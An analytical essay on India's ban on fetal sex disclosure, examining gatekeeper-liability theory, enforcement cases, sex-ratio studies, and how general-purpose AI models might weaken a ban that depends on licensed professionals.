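# AI models and bans enforced through licensed professionals: the case of fetal sex determination

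## How a ban can depend on licensed professionals

Some laws forbid an act that only trained people can perform, and governments enforce them by supervising those people rather than the general public. Bans on prenatal sex determination, for example, forbid anyone to find out the sex of a fetus and tell the parents. India and China both have such a ban to prevent sex-selective abortion, which in both countries mostly ends pregnancies with girls. Ultrasound is the usual way to determine the sex, but doctors also use it to check that a pregnancy is going well. A doctor may therefore perform the scan, and often should, but may not tell the parents the fetus's sex.

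Demand for sex selection is strong. *Sex selection and non-invasive prenatal testing* (Bowman-Smart, Savulescu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to dowries in India, reliance on sons for financial security in China, and family names that pass down the male line. Smaller families increase the demand, since a couple planning two children has fewer chances of a boy than one planning five. Abortion is legal in India, and a clinic that performs one may have no way of knowing that the fetus's sex was the reason. India's 1994 law, the PCPNDT Act, therefore targets information about fetal sex.

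### What the forbidden act requires

Telling parents the sex of a fetus from a scan requires a machine, someone who can get a usable image from it, someone who can read the image, and someone willing to say what it shows. In an ordinary clinic, one person provides the last three. Because all four are necessary, a government that firmly controls one of them can ignore the rest. The ban fails once parents can get all four from people or things that nobody supervises.

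Some of these inputs are much easier to control than others. Machines are bulky and expensive, and an inspector can count them. Someone who knows how to take the image must be in the room with the patient, but the image can then be sent to a reader in another country. Willingness to disclose the sex is the hardest to observe, because telling someone takes a moment and leaves no record.

A ban on telling parents the sex of a fetus works by deterring doctors, who can still identify the sex but risk losing their licences if they disclose it. This is enough as long as everyone who can read a fetal scan has a licence to lose. Software that could read a scan would let parents learn the sex without asking a licensed professional to interpret it.

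### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) developed a general theory of this kind of enforcement. In his theory, gatekeeper liability falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The standard examples are lawyers and accountants. A company that wants to sell shares on false figures needs an audit and a legal opinion to close the deal, so the professionals can stop the fraud by declining to provide them.

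Conscripting third parties in this way is not always sensible, and Kraakman set four conditions for it, which Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which gives a fifth item. Put as questions for any control, old or new, they are roughly these:

1. Is the misconduct serious, and do workable penalties on the people who want it done fail to deter it?
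2. Does the third party lack a sufficient reason of its own to refuse?
3. Can and will the third party stop the act reliably, whatever the client wants and wherever else the client could go?
4. Can legal rules get the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost?
5. What does the control cost people who have done nothing wrong?

The scan is a good candidate by the first two criteria. The parents and the doctor both want the conversation kept private, and nobody present has a reason to complain. To convict the parents, a prosecutor would have to prove what they heard and why they then ended the pregnancy. A clinic also gains nothing by staying silent, since the parents pay for the scan and leave happier if they get an answer.

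An auditor has to search accounts to find fraud, but a doctor under a blanket ban on disclosing fetal sex doesn't have to detect anything, because the rule is to tell nobody. The state has the harder task of finding out whether the doctor kept quiet.

The theory does not fit perfectly, because Kraakman's gatekeeper is a third party to someone else's wrong, while a doctor who discloses the sex commits the offence personally. But the ban is meant to prevent the abortion that may follow, and the doctor is a third party to that plan who can block it by refusing to disclose the sex. That seems close enough for the theory's conditions to apply.

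A ban without exceptions does considerable harm to innocent people, because it withholds the sex of the fetus from all parents in order to stop some from misusing the information. Many parents want to know the sex so that they can prepare or feel closer to the child. Bowman-Smart and colleagues cite a 2016 Swedish study in which half of the pregnant women wanted to learn it from a blood test. A few parents have a medical reason. For example, a woman who carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, may need to know the sex before she decides on further testing.

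The third condition is the hardest to meet. If one doctor in ten were willing to reveal the sex of a fetus, a couple who asked seven doctors picked at random would have about an even chance of finding out (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). The state therefore needs a way to get nearly every doctor to comply, rather than just most of them.

### What a licence adds

A ban may be easier to enforce against licensed professionals because they can lose their licences. In *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, Jonathan Darrow (2014) extends Kraakman's gatekeeper framework to doctors, who can withhold prescriptions, and treats government licensing as a "second-level" gatekeeper that regulates the first. On the standard economic account of deterrence, a doctor who thinks only about money will disclose the sex of a fetus if the fee exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If losing the licence would cost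 a thousand times the fee, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it is enough to cancel the gain. Someone with no licence has much less to lose, so the same inspections would deter them far less.

But doctors are imperfect gatekeepers. Several of the reasons Darrow gives for why they prescribe drugs that barely work also apply to fetal sex determination: patients ask for a particular thing, medical culture respects patients' wishes, time is short, and granting the request ends the visit on good terms. Andrew Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) lists the known weaknesses of corporate gatekeepers: they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and gaps open in the monitoring when several of them work on one transaction. A private scan clinic depends on its patients for money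 in much the same way.

Darrow also briefly mentions a different kind of failure, in which a patient buys a drug over the counter and no doctor takes part in the decision. Better inspection of doctors might keep them from giving in to pressure, but it would not prevent these purchases.

Gatekeepers can also do more than refuse. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, from chaperones, who watch over a client through a long relationship, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A doctor who performs scans is most like a bouncer, but admits every patient and withholds only the sex of the fetus. Tuch supports a proposal to make corporate gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity, but sees a difficulty in deciding how broad the immunity should be. Broad immunity gives gatekeepers little reason to stay careful after they have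 reported, while narrow immunity makes reporting an extra burden. A duty to report would have a more basic problem for scans, because doctors could usually report only that the parents asked about the sex, and many parents ask out of curiosity.

### Laws that rely on difficulty

To the extent that the third condition held for scans, it held because hardly anyone outside the profession could interpret the image. No statute created this barrier. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), Harry Surden calls such barriers latent structural constraints. They result from the current state of technology and keep an act rare, although nobody designed them to do so. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out.

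One of Surden's examples is court records, which are open to the public and may contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records existed only on paper, finding one person's details meant going to the records office, asking a clerk for the files and searching through what could be thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so the information was private in practice. Putting searchable copies online removed that protection, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

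Surden argues that such losses tend to be abrupt. Laws deter by degrees because people can break them, and some will whenever they stand to gain. A structural constraint mostly prevents people from acting at all, and there is not much middle ground between an act that almost nobody can manage and one that almost anybody can. Policymakers are also likely to overlook the barrier while it stands, because they have no reason to ask what prevents an act that rarely happens.

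Surden's privacy examples mostly concern interests that no law protected. Copyright is a closer parallel to fetal sex determination because both involve a legal prohibition. Copyright law relied on the fact that duplicating a work took labour and expensive equipment. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed most of that labour and expense, so preventing copying depended much more on the prohibition itself. Surden interprets digital rights management, the software locks that limit copying, as a deliberate attempt to make copying difficult again.

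Scans differ from both cases because many doctors could determine fetal sex. The difficulty of doing so meant that anyone who wanted the answer had to go through a group of people whom the state could list, inspect and strike off. If that difficulty disappears, the ban can stop working even if every doctor in the country obeys it. But how far it disappears depends on the input, because a tool that makes images easy to read does not by itself give anyone a machine or help them take the picture.

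Surden ends with three questions for lawmakers: what difficulty or expense does the new technology reduce, which unwanted acts was it preventing, and what else could prevent those acts without restricting the technology's other uses? The last question matters because latent barriers block useful acts as well as harmful ones. The difficulty that keeps parents from reading a scan also keeps a midwife in a remote clinic from spotting a dangerous complication. Restoring the whole barrier would lose the benefit of removing it for the midwife, so Surden's rule of thumb is to restrain only the conduct known to be harmful.

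### General-purpose models, hosted and open-weight

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running examples through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. They traditionally trained medical imaging software on one type of image for one task. They train a general-purpose model on a huge and varied body of material, and it performs many tasks that nobody separately built into it. A general-purpose model that takes images together with text and answers in text is called a vision-language model.

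General-purpose models are harder to regulate than programs made for reading fetal scans. A company selling such a program knows what it is for, and a government can require a permit for it. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how well it reads fetal scans until somebody tests it, and most of its users will never show it one.

Who runs the model matters at least as much. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that its provider controls, and every question and answer passes through those computers. The provider can train the model to decline certain requests, screen messages with a second program, keep records, close accounts, and quickly change the model for all users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model offline, and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further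 on a small set of chosen examples. The developer does not see these users' questions and cannot recall the copies. Another company can host an open-weight model and refuse requests, but its customers can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

In Kraakman's terms, the provider of a hosted model is a possible gatekeeper, while the developer of an open-weight model can act as one mainly before release. Zittrain described a similar divide in file sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to swap copyrighted files, but by Zittrain's account the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution or use of such software. The newest networks often had no central site or service that a court could shut down. Zittrain expected pressure to shift to programmers, who might have to write software that they could recall or modify after users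 had obtained it. A model's developer ordinarily cannot recall or modify a copy of the weights on a private disk.

### How sex ratios are measured

Because a disclosure leaves no record, much of the evidence on whether a ban works has to come from births. The usual measure is the sex ratio at birth, and there are two ways of stating it. Most international work gives the number of boys born per 100 girls, and Bowman-Smart and colleagues put the natural value at about 105. Indian statistics commonly give girls per 1,000 boys. The conversion is

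girls per 1,000 boys = 100,000 ÷ (boys per 100 girls),

so 105 boys per 100 girls is 100,000 ÷ 105, or about 952 girls per 1,000 boys. The two scales run in opposite directions, which is easy to trip over: when fewer girls are born, the first figure rises and the second falls. India's civil registration data, as Bowman-Smart and colleagues report them, went from 110 boys per 100 girls in 2011 to 114 in 2016. On the Indian scale that is a fall from about 909 to about 877.

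A difference of a few points in the sex ratio at birth represents many births. At the natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls, there would be about 108.6 girls for every 114 boys (114 ÷ 1.05). If only 100 girls are born, about 8 percent of the expected girls are missing, assuming the number of boys is what it would have been anyway.

Small samples are nearly useless for this purpose. Among 1,000 births at the natural ratio, chance alone will produce between about 93 and 119 boys per 100 girls 95% of the time. Among a million births, the range shrinks to between 104.6 and 105.4. Large national series count only reported births, so some of China's apparent surplus of boys may reflect girls whom families did not register under the one-child policy. Between censuses, China uses surveys that count children under five, which also reflect any difference between boys and girls in deaths after birth.

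## India puts the ban on clinics and scan operators, from 1988

Indian doctors began to use amniocentesis, a test on fluid from around the fetus, in the mid-1970s to look for genetic disorders. The test also reveals the sex of the fetus, and private clinics were soon selling it for that purpose. Later in the decade, the central government stopped public hospitals from using the test to determine sex but did not restrict private clinics. Ultrasound then made the trade much larger, because a scan costs less, carries less risk and is a routine part of pregnancy care.

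Maharashtra, the state that includes Bombay, passed India's first law against fetal sex determination in 1988, after a campaign by women's groups and health activists. The law applied only within the state, so a couple could still travel to a clinic elsewhere. The 1991 census counted 945 girls for every 1,000 boys aged six and under. The journalists Mishra and Jain (2026) report in *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India* that this ratio alarmed activists and policy experts, who found that clinics across the country were misusing ultrasound. Parliament passed the PCPNDT Act in 1994, and it came into force in 1996.

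For several years many scan clinics did not even register. Activists went to the Supreme Court in 2000 to get the Act enforced. Parliament's amendments, which took effect in 2003, extended the ban to methods of choosing a child's sex before conception, tightened record-keeping for ultrasound and gave officials more power to investigate.

### What a clinic has to do

The Act forbids anyone to communicate the sex of a fetus to the pregnant woman, her relatives or anyone else "by words, signs or in any other manner", as the Supreme Court of India quoted the provision in *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra and Another* (2026). Another provision forbids anyone to perform a scan or other test to find out the sex. Officials can hardly check either rule directly, so the Act adds duties that are easier to check.

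Every clinic that scans pregnant women has to register with the Appropriate Authority, which can suspend or cancel the registration. For a state, the Authority is a committee of three: a senior health official, a representative of women's organisations and a government lawyer. For a district, the state can appoint a single official. Maharashtra uses the district civil surgeon, a government doctor, while Bulandshahr, a district of Uttar Pradesh, has the district magistrate, who runs the general administration. A separate committee of eight, including three medical experts and three social workers, advises each Authority on registrations and complaints.

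Only qualified people may perform scans, which in practice means gynaecologists, radiologists and other registered doctors. Rules from 2014 require doctors without a specialist qualification to train for six months first. Whoever performs the scan must sign the record and add their medical registration number, so an inspector can trace every recorded scan to a licensed doctor.

The doctor must also have a medical reason for the scan and record it. Form F, the record for each scan, lists 23 reasons for an ultrasound, from dating the pregnancy to checking the placenta, and the doctor ticks the one that applies. A request from the woman or her family does not count as a referral. Doctors may use ultrasound to determine the sex only when diagnosing sex-linked diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

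The clinic uses the same form to record the patient's name and address, the stage of her pregnancy, who referred her, what the scan found, who received the result, and the number and ages of her living sons and daughters. An inspector could use the information about her children, which has no bearing on most scans, to spot a clinic whose patients are mostly mothers of girls.

Form F ends with two signed declarations. The woman declares that she does not want to know the sex of her fetus, and the doctor declares that he or she has "neither detected nor disclosed" it. An honest doctor can find this awkward to sign, because someone who checks a fetus carefully for abnormalities may notice its sex without looking for it.

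Under the Act, anything missing or inaccurate in the record of an ultrasound counts as a breach of the rules against determining or disclosing the sex, unless the person who performed the scan proves otherwise. If a prosecutor finds a blank space on the form, the burden is therefore on the doctor to show that nobody told the parents the sex.

The Appropriate Authority can summon witnesses, demand documents, enter and search a clinic, and seize its records and equipment. Under the rules, it should look into a complaint within 24 hours and finish within 48. It can also act before any court has heard the case. In the *Dr. Ramesh* case, the doctor appeared before the advisory committee in Maharashtra on 22 March 2016, and an order to suspend his scan centre and seize the machine came the next day. He later got the machine and the registration back.

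If the case goes to court and ends in a conviction, these are the maximum penalties:

| | First offence | Later offences |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, clinic owners and clinic staff | 3 years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees | 5 years in prison and a fine of 50,000 rupees |
| People who seek a test to learn or select the sex | 3 years in prison and a fine of 50,000 rupees | 5 years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees |

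A convicted doctor is also removed from the medical register, for five years after a first offence and permanently after a second. The state medical council can suspend the doctor once a court frames charges, and the suspension can last until the case ends. The penalties for seeking a test do not apply to a woman who was forced to have it.

One illegal scan can bring in more than the maximum fine for a first offence. The women's rights advocate Varsha Deshpande told Mishra and Jain that an illegal test can cost as little as 5,000 rupees (about US$53) in rural areas and up to 200,000 rupees in cities. The main deterrents are therefore prison and the loss of the licence.

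### Why disclosures leave so little evidence

Shabiya (not her real name), a 28-year-old from Uttar Pradesh, went to a scan centre with her husband and in-laws, who had told her it was a routine check-up. The doctor told her to pray that the report would be written in blue pen, not red. After the scan, the doctor congratulated her and said the pen was blue. She worked out from her family's relief that blue meant a boy and red meant a girl. The family had paid the doctor 25,000 rupees.

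The doctor broke the law, since the ban covers signs as well as words. But an inspector who visited the next day would have found an ordinary report in blue ink. The clinic could have filled in Form F perfectly, with both declarations signed, and a recording of the conversation would have contained nothing about the fetus's sex. Other doctors use different codes. One wrote "100 per cent", which locally meant a boy, on the hand of Anandi Kale, an activist who posed as a patient.

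The family cannot safely report the doctor because seeking the test is itself an offence, with a maximum fine for a first offence five times the doctor's. A woman in Shabiya's position might escape punishment by showing that her family had forced her, but that would mean accusing them. Punishing customers may deter some, but it also removes the witnesses needed for a case against the doctor.

Even people who have been cheated are unlikely to complain. According to Mishra and Jain, some agents show families recorded images of a fetus on a laptop instead of performing a real examination. A family that finds out at the birth would have to admit to an offence to report the fraud.

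Officials and activists therefore send pregnant women to clinics as decoys who can serve as witnesses. In Rajasthan in 2023, an agent offered a discounted test to a woman whom Mishra and Jain call Manisha, who already had a daughter. She and her husband, who were working with a local charity that runs sting operations, agreed to pay 10,000 rupees. The agent's group took her into the desert, where a radiologist scanned her in the back of a van, told her that the fetus was a girl and offered an abortion on the spot. The police then arrested him and his accomplices. He also ran a registered scan centre in Jaipur, the state capital, but inspecting its records would not have revealed what he was doing in the van.

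Decoy operations can produce direct evidence of a disclosure, but they are hard to do in large numbers. Each one needs a pregnant woman who is willing to be scanned by someone she believes to be a criminal. The Delhi government offers decoys up to 150,000 rupees and informers up to 50,000. Several decoys told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused were still calling them years after the arrest, pressing them to withdraw their complaints or offering bribes. If the operator reveals the sex in code, the decoy's evidence is also weaker, because she has to persuade a court of what the words or the ink meant.

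### Prosecution for paperwork

Incomplete forms are much easier to obtain than a witness, and doctors have long objected to prosecutions based on them. In 2017 the Federation of Obstetrics and Gynaecological Societies of India (FOGSI) asked the Supreme Court to decriminalise mistakes in paperwork. According to SabrangIndia's *Supreme Court refuses to read down sections of PCPNDT Act*, the federation argued that the law treated these mistakes as equivalent to determining the sex of a fetus, and that this violated the constitutional rights to equality before the law and to practise a profession.

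In May 2019, the Supreme Court of India dismissed the petition in *Federation of Obstetrics and Gynecological Societies of India v. Union of India*. It held that every part of Form F is mandatory, and it upheld both the criminal penalties and the suspension of doctors before trial. The judges wrote that failing to keep records was more than a clerical error and was a "springboard" for foeticide. They added that the records are often the only way to make sure a clinic is not determining sex.

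That last argument is partly right. A clinic that scans patients off the books will have missing forms, and if inspectors could not punish missing forms, the easiest way to hide an illegal scan would be to write nothing down. But the argument is much weaker for small gaps in a form that exists. The doctor with the blue pen has every reason to keep perfect records, while a busy doctor who never discloses anything may leave an address blank. Strict rules about Form F therefore help inspectors catch unrecorded scans more than disclosures made during recorded ones.

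The *Dr. Ramesh* case was mainly about blanks and errors of this kind. The doctor argued that they were inadvertent and that keeping the records was the job of the hospital's staff. In June 2026, ten years after officials searched his centre, the Supreme Court of India refused to stop the prosecution and left the question of how serious the faults were for trial. The judges acknowledged that the sex ratio had improved, but they called the progress "incomplete and uneven" and said that strict enforcement of the Act remained essential.

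### Harassment and undetected offences

Doctors say the law harasses people who have done nothing seriously wrong. The dispute arose again when Maharashtra considered prosecuting repeat offenders under its organised crime law. Mishra and Jain report that the local medical council opposed this, arguing that some cases under the PCPNDT Act arise from procedural lapses in documentation. Even radiologists who are acquitted may have their clinics closed and spend years in court.

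Activists reply that the authorities miss almost all violations. Sumathi BG, a Bangalore activist who has uncovered several illegal networks, said the registered cases are "not even one per cent of what's happening." Nobody can measure this figure directly, but the official statistics make it believable. In 2022 a parliamentary committee counted 3,158 court cases and 617 convictions under the Act over 25 years, or about 126 cases and 25 convictions a year across India. Eighteen states had no cases. Hundreds of the cases without convictions were still pending in Rajasthan and Maharashtra alone.

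Those totals cover every offence under the Act, including faulty records, but more recent figures count disclosure alone. *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases* (Kshatriya, 2026) cites Health Ministry data showing 184 cases of communicating the sex of a fetus across India in 2023–25, or about 61 a year. India has more than 20 million births a year, and a pregnant woman typically has two to four routine scans. If those 61 cases were one percent of all illegal disclosures, there would be about 6,100 disclosures a year, and the shortage of girls at birth points to far more than that.

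The number of cases is also a poor guide to whether disclosure is becoming more or less common. Gujarat registered 4 cases in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. A few successful raids or an unusually active official would be enough to produce the jump in 2024, and doctors' willingness to disclose the sex is unlikely to have risen and fallen so sharply.

With so few convictions, the deterrent is weaker than the penalties suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that India has 50,000 scan clinics, that one in twenty reveals fetal sex for a fee, and that all 25 convictions a year fall on those 2,500 clinics. Each of those clinics then has a 1 in 100 chance of a conviction each year. A doctor who reveals the sex of one fetus a week for 25,000 rupees makes 1.3 million rupees a year, so a conviction would have to cost 130 million rupees (about US$1.4 million) to offset that income. Five years off the medical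 register would probably cost most doctors much less. The prospect of prison adds to the deterrent, and so does suspension, which needs no conviction. But on these assumptions the threat would still be too weak to deter a doctor who cares only about money.

The doctors and the activists can both be right, because officials who need to show results tend to bring the cases that are easiest to prove, which are about paperwork. As a result, honest doctors can face too many prosecutions and dishonest ones too few. More inspections of the same kind would probably lead to more prosecutions of honest doctors without catching many more dishonest ones. Decoy operations are more likely to catch dishonest doctors, but they cost more and depend on women willing to take the risk.

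### Who may investigate

Until August 2026 it was also unclear whether the police could investigate these offences. The Act makes every offence "cognizable", which in Indian law ordinarily means the police can investigate without a court's permission. But it also prevents a court from taking up a case unless the complaint comes from the Appropriate Authority, an authorised officer, or someone who has given the Authority at least fifteen days' notice. High Courts disagreed about how to reconcile the two rules. The Supreme Court of India's *State of Uttar Pradesh and Another v. Brij Pal Singh and Another* (2026) lists nine High Court decisions in favour of police involvement and nine against.

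The case had begun with a secret tip to the district magistrate of Bulandshahr, who sent an official to run a decoy operation. A raid on a hospital followed, and the police registered a case and filed charges. The central government defended the role of the police, arguing that keeping them out would give offenders "backdoor immunity". The Health Ministry pointed out that the Act gives the Appropriate Authority no power of arrest. The Madras High Court had raised the same problem in 2022, saying that if the police could not step in, nobody could promptly arrest someone about to carry out more tests.

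The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled that the Appropriate Authority investigates and that the police may assist only at its request. A police investigation would normally end in a chargesheet, which sets out the accusations for a court, but no court could act on one under this Act. The judges also thought that the police lacked the necessary medical knowledge and that doctors needed protection from harassment and intimidation. The police can still investigate other crimes that emerge in the same case.

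The ruling gives doctors some of what they wanted, since police can no longer open a case against a clinic under the Act on their own initiative. Doctors are still liable for mistakes in Form F. The ruling also leaves enforcement to officials such as civil surgeons and district magistrates, many of whom also have a hospital or a whole district to run. A state that wants more cases against doctors who disclose fetal sex will have to give those officials time and staff.

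Older cases that the police started are now at risk. In 2017, officials in Delhi accused a dealer of selling medical equipment without registration, and the police opened a case. A magistrate took it up in 2022 on the basis of the police chargesheet. The Appropriate Authority filed its own complaint only in November 2024, according to the Delhi High Court's *Naresh Kumar Gupta & Anr vs State Nct Of Delhi And Anr* (2026). The magistrate then tried to continue the existing case as though the complaint had started it. In November 2026 the High Court held that the late complaint could not make up for the case's illegal start, according to LiveLaw's *Subsequent Complaint By Appropriate Authority Can't Cure Illegal Cognizance* (2026).

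An Authority that files its own complaint from the start is in a stronger position. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that such a complaint can go ahead even after a magistrate has discharged the accused in a separate police case, according to a summary by the legal site LawWeb (2026). *Illegal Search Doesn't Automatically Warrant Quashing Of Criminal Complaint* (Chishti, 2026) reports that seven months later the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused to throw out a complaint against an ultrasound centre. The court held that even an unlawful search does not automatically end the prosecution.

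The Supreme Court also ended a case it had used to supervise enforcement. The Voluntary Health Association of Punjab had petitioned it in 2006 for better implementation of the Act, and in 2016 the Court issued directions that its judgment in *Union of India v. Indian Radiological and Imaging Association and Ors* (2018) describes as comprehensive. It closed the petition in November 2026 because of amendments made over the intervening years, according to Anjum (2026), in *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act*. Campaigners who think a state is neglecting the Act can no longer use that petition to seek new orders.

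## What the bans did to births, 1987–2026

A law that produces about 25 convictions a year could still prevent many abortions, because doctors who keep quiet about a fetus's sex for fear of prosecution don't appear in court statistics. Birth records are a better test of the law's effect. *Missing Girls in India* (Sahni, Verma and colleagues, 2008) used records from St Stephen's Hospital in Delhi, which go back to 1900. It calculated the number of girls born per 1,000 boys in one year from the middle of each decade, covering 33,524 deliveries in all.

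There were 943 girls born per 1,000 boys in the mid-1980s and 855 in the mid-1990s, just before the PCPNDT Act came into force. In 2005 the ratio was 865, and Sahni and colleagues concluded that the Act had made little difference. The ratio was much lower among second children whose older sibling was a girl, since their parents had more reason to intervene. It was 610 in 1994–95 and 629 ten years later.

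Hospital staff note a baby's sex at delivery, before neglect or infanticide can affect the count. But these records come from one hospital, at a time when about two thirds of Indian births took place outside medical institutions. A family that knows it is expecting a boy may also be more willing to pay for a hospital birth. The samples are also small. The 95% margin of error on the change from 855 to 865 runs from a fall of about 50 points to a rise of nearly 80, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

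More seriously, the study has no comparison group. Over those ten years, ultrasound became cheaper and easier to find, and couples wanted fewer children, so the ratio might have fallen much further without the Act.

### Maharashtra as the comparison

Maharashtra already had a similar law from 1988, so the national Act changed little there when it came into force in 1996. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, used this difference in timing. They matched more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns across the 1991 and 2001 censuses, and looked at the number of girls per 1,000 boys aged six and under. Their basic calculation was

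effect of the Act = (change in the newly covered states) − (change in Maharashtra).

Maharashtra's change stands in for what would have happened elsewhere if the law had stayed the same. The results for villages were as follows:

| Villages compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change in other states | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-districts touching the state border | −20.3 | −13.5 | +13.1 (not significant) |
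| Rest of the border districts | −26.6 | −6.8 | +19.9 (weakly significant) |
| Maharashtra and neighbouring states, without border districts | −34.3 | −7.2 | +26.4 |
| All of Maharashtra and neighbouring states | −28.4 | −7.5 | +21.7 |
| Maharashtra and all other major states | −28.4 | −8.8 | +23.3, or +13.7 in a more flexible model |

The estimates adjust for literacy, caste, village size, local clinics and similar differences, so they do not exactly match the gap between the two columns. Nandi and Deolalikar expected the weak result along the border because couples in Maharashtra could visit a clinic just across the border until 1996, which left the state's own ban with little force there. The national Act closed that route, so it affected these couples too. For towns, the estimated gain was 13.9 points in the largest sample, while the estimates from the three smaller samples were too uncertain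 to support a conclusion.

They conclude that the Act raised the ratio by 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys and that without it India would have had at least 106,000 fewer girls. The figure of 106,000 looks far too low for an increase of that size. The 2001 census counted about 85 million boys aged six and under, so even without Maharashtra, 14 more girls per 1,000 boys would be around a million girls.

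The estimate depends on whether Maharashtra is a fair comparison for the other states. In every comparison the ratio fell further in Maharashtra, which had the older ban, than in the other states taken together, which would be surprising if bans worked well. Maharashtra is also richer and more urban than most of India, and ultrasound may have spread faster there in the 1990s. In that case the Act would explain little of the smaller fall elsewhere. Nandi and Deolalikar concede that the evidence for parallel trends before the Act is "not fully conclusive". It is also unclear how the Act could have had a large effect so early, when many clinics had not registered by 2000. Perhaps it was enough that the Act frightened some doctors and led others to raise their prices.

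The estimate is compatible with the Delhi records, though. In the villages of the neighbouring states, the ratio fell from about 970 in 1991 to 962 in 2001. If it had fallen as far as Maharashtra's, it would have ended at about 941. So the law did not stop the decline, but if the estimate is right, it prevented most of the fall that would otherwise have occurred.

### Which families the ban reached

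Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, tried to rely less on one state. They added a second comparison, Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002, and also used the sex of the first child. Parents in India rarely select for sex at the first birth, so the sex of a firstborn is close to random. But couples whose first child is a girl are much more likely to abort a later female fetus. An effective ban should therefore raise the share of girls among later births mainly in those families.

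Rastogi and Sharma studied about 333,000 second and later births between 1989 and 2002. After the ban, the chance that a child was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points in families with a firstborn girl, relative to families with a firstborn boy. Only 1.5 points of this came from a rise in families with a firstborn girl. The rest came from an apparent fall in families with a firstborn boy, which the ban would cause only if those parents had been selecting girls, and which may be chance. For all families together, the rise was 0.3 points, or about 11 more girls per 1,000 boys. That is close to Nandi and Deolalikar's lower figure, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

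Among the poorest 60 percent of households, births of girls rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points in families with a firstborn girl, again relative to families with a firstborn boy. The richest 40 percent showed no detectable change. The estimates were almost the same when Rastogi and Sharma excluded border areas, so the richer families were probably not just travelling to a neighbouring state for scans, since they could pay for an illegal one nearer home.

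This pattern suggests that the ban raised the price of sex determination more than it prevented it. When some doctors refused, the remaining ones became more expensive, and poorer couples stopped seeking the test. Kraakman's third condition, that the client should have nowhere else to go, held only for people who could not afford to keep looking.

A ban on the abortion itself may do even less. In *Sex-selective Abortion Bans are Not Associated with Changes in Sex Ratios*, Nandi, Kalantry and Citro (2014) studied Asian populations in Illinois and Pennsylvania, which banned abortions sought because of the fetus's sex, and found no associated change in sex ratios. India's Act controls the scan instead, and the two settings differ too much for the American result to show how much India gained.

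### Girls born because selection was blocked

Preventing a sex-selective abortion does not make the parents want a daughter, so they may discriminate against her after birth instead. Dasgupta and Sharma (2021), in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?*, used the staggered start of the Indian bans to study whether this happened. In *How does a ban on sex-selective abortions affect child health*, they describe two ways it could happen. Couples may keep having children until they get a son, which leaves less money and attention for each child, and more of the girls born may be unwanted.

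Child mortality rose by 25 percent in families with a firstborn girl, relative to families with a firstborn boy, according to the International Economic Association's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education of children in India*. In the families with a firstborn girl, mothers also made fewer antenatal visits and breastfed for less time, fewer mothers and children received vaccines, and parents had more children. The 25 percent figure covers all the children in these families, not only the girls born because of the ban.

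These deaths may have erased some of the gain at birth within a few years. They do not cancel the benefit that Nandi and Deolalikar found, because that estimate is based on living children up to the age of six and so already excludes any girls who were born because of the ban and died young.

Rastogi and Sharma also found that the gap between boys' and girls' schooling widened in the states where the ban was new. Relative to boys, girls became 2.3 percentage points less likely to finish tenth grade, 3.5 points less likely to finish twelfth grade and 3.2 points less likely to enter university. The gap widened because boys' schooling improved, while girls' did not fall. Rastogi and Sharma attribute the improvement to parents concentrating their money on sons. They did not find that larger families accounted for the gap, so having more siblings may matter for health without explaining the gap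 in education.

The schooling result is weaker than the one on births. None of the three national estimates is significant at the 5 percent level once the statistics account for having only two comparison states. The ages are also a problem, because the survey took place in 2015–16, when people born between 1997 and 2002 were roughly 13 to 19 and most were too young to have entered university in any state. Maharashtra and Jammu and Kashmir started with better school results, so these could fall further when the sample shifted to younger people. That alone could make boys elsewhere appear to catch up, and it could distort the gap between boys and girls in a direction that is hard to predict.

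It is also hard to say who is worse off because of the ban. A girl whose parents would have aborted her may get less schooling than the average girl, but without the ban she would not have been born. Her older sisters are more clearly harmed, since they would have been born anyway and their parents' spending is now divided among more children. The findings seem to support spending money on these families more than dropping the ban.

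### Patients who cannot get a scan

The Act restricts who may use an ultrasound machine, so it also affects patients who are not pregnant. Ultrasound can show a blood clot in a leg, fluid around a lung or bleeding after an accident, and a portable machine can run on a battery. Phutke, Laux and colleagues (2018), in *Ultrasound in rural India*, argue that the rural poor lose most from the restrictions. Radiologists work mainly in cities, the six-month course takes rural doctors away from their patients for too long, and a clinic without a qualified operator cannot legally keep a machine. In the part of Chhattisgarh they describe, a primary health centre with an ultrasound machine would be very unusual, so patients travel to a city for a scan or go without one.

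Six months is a long time to learn the simpler uses of ultrasound. Phutke and colleagues cite a refugee camp in Tanzania where health workers used it often after four days of training. But a person trained to look for bleeding could also learn to identify the sex of a fetus, which could undermine the law.

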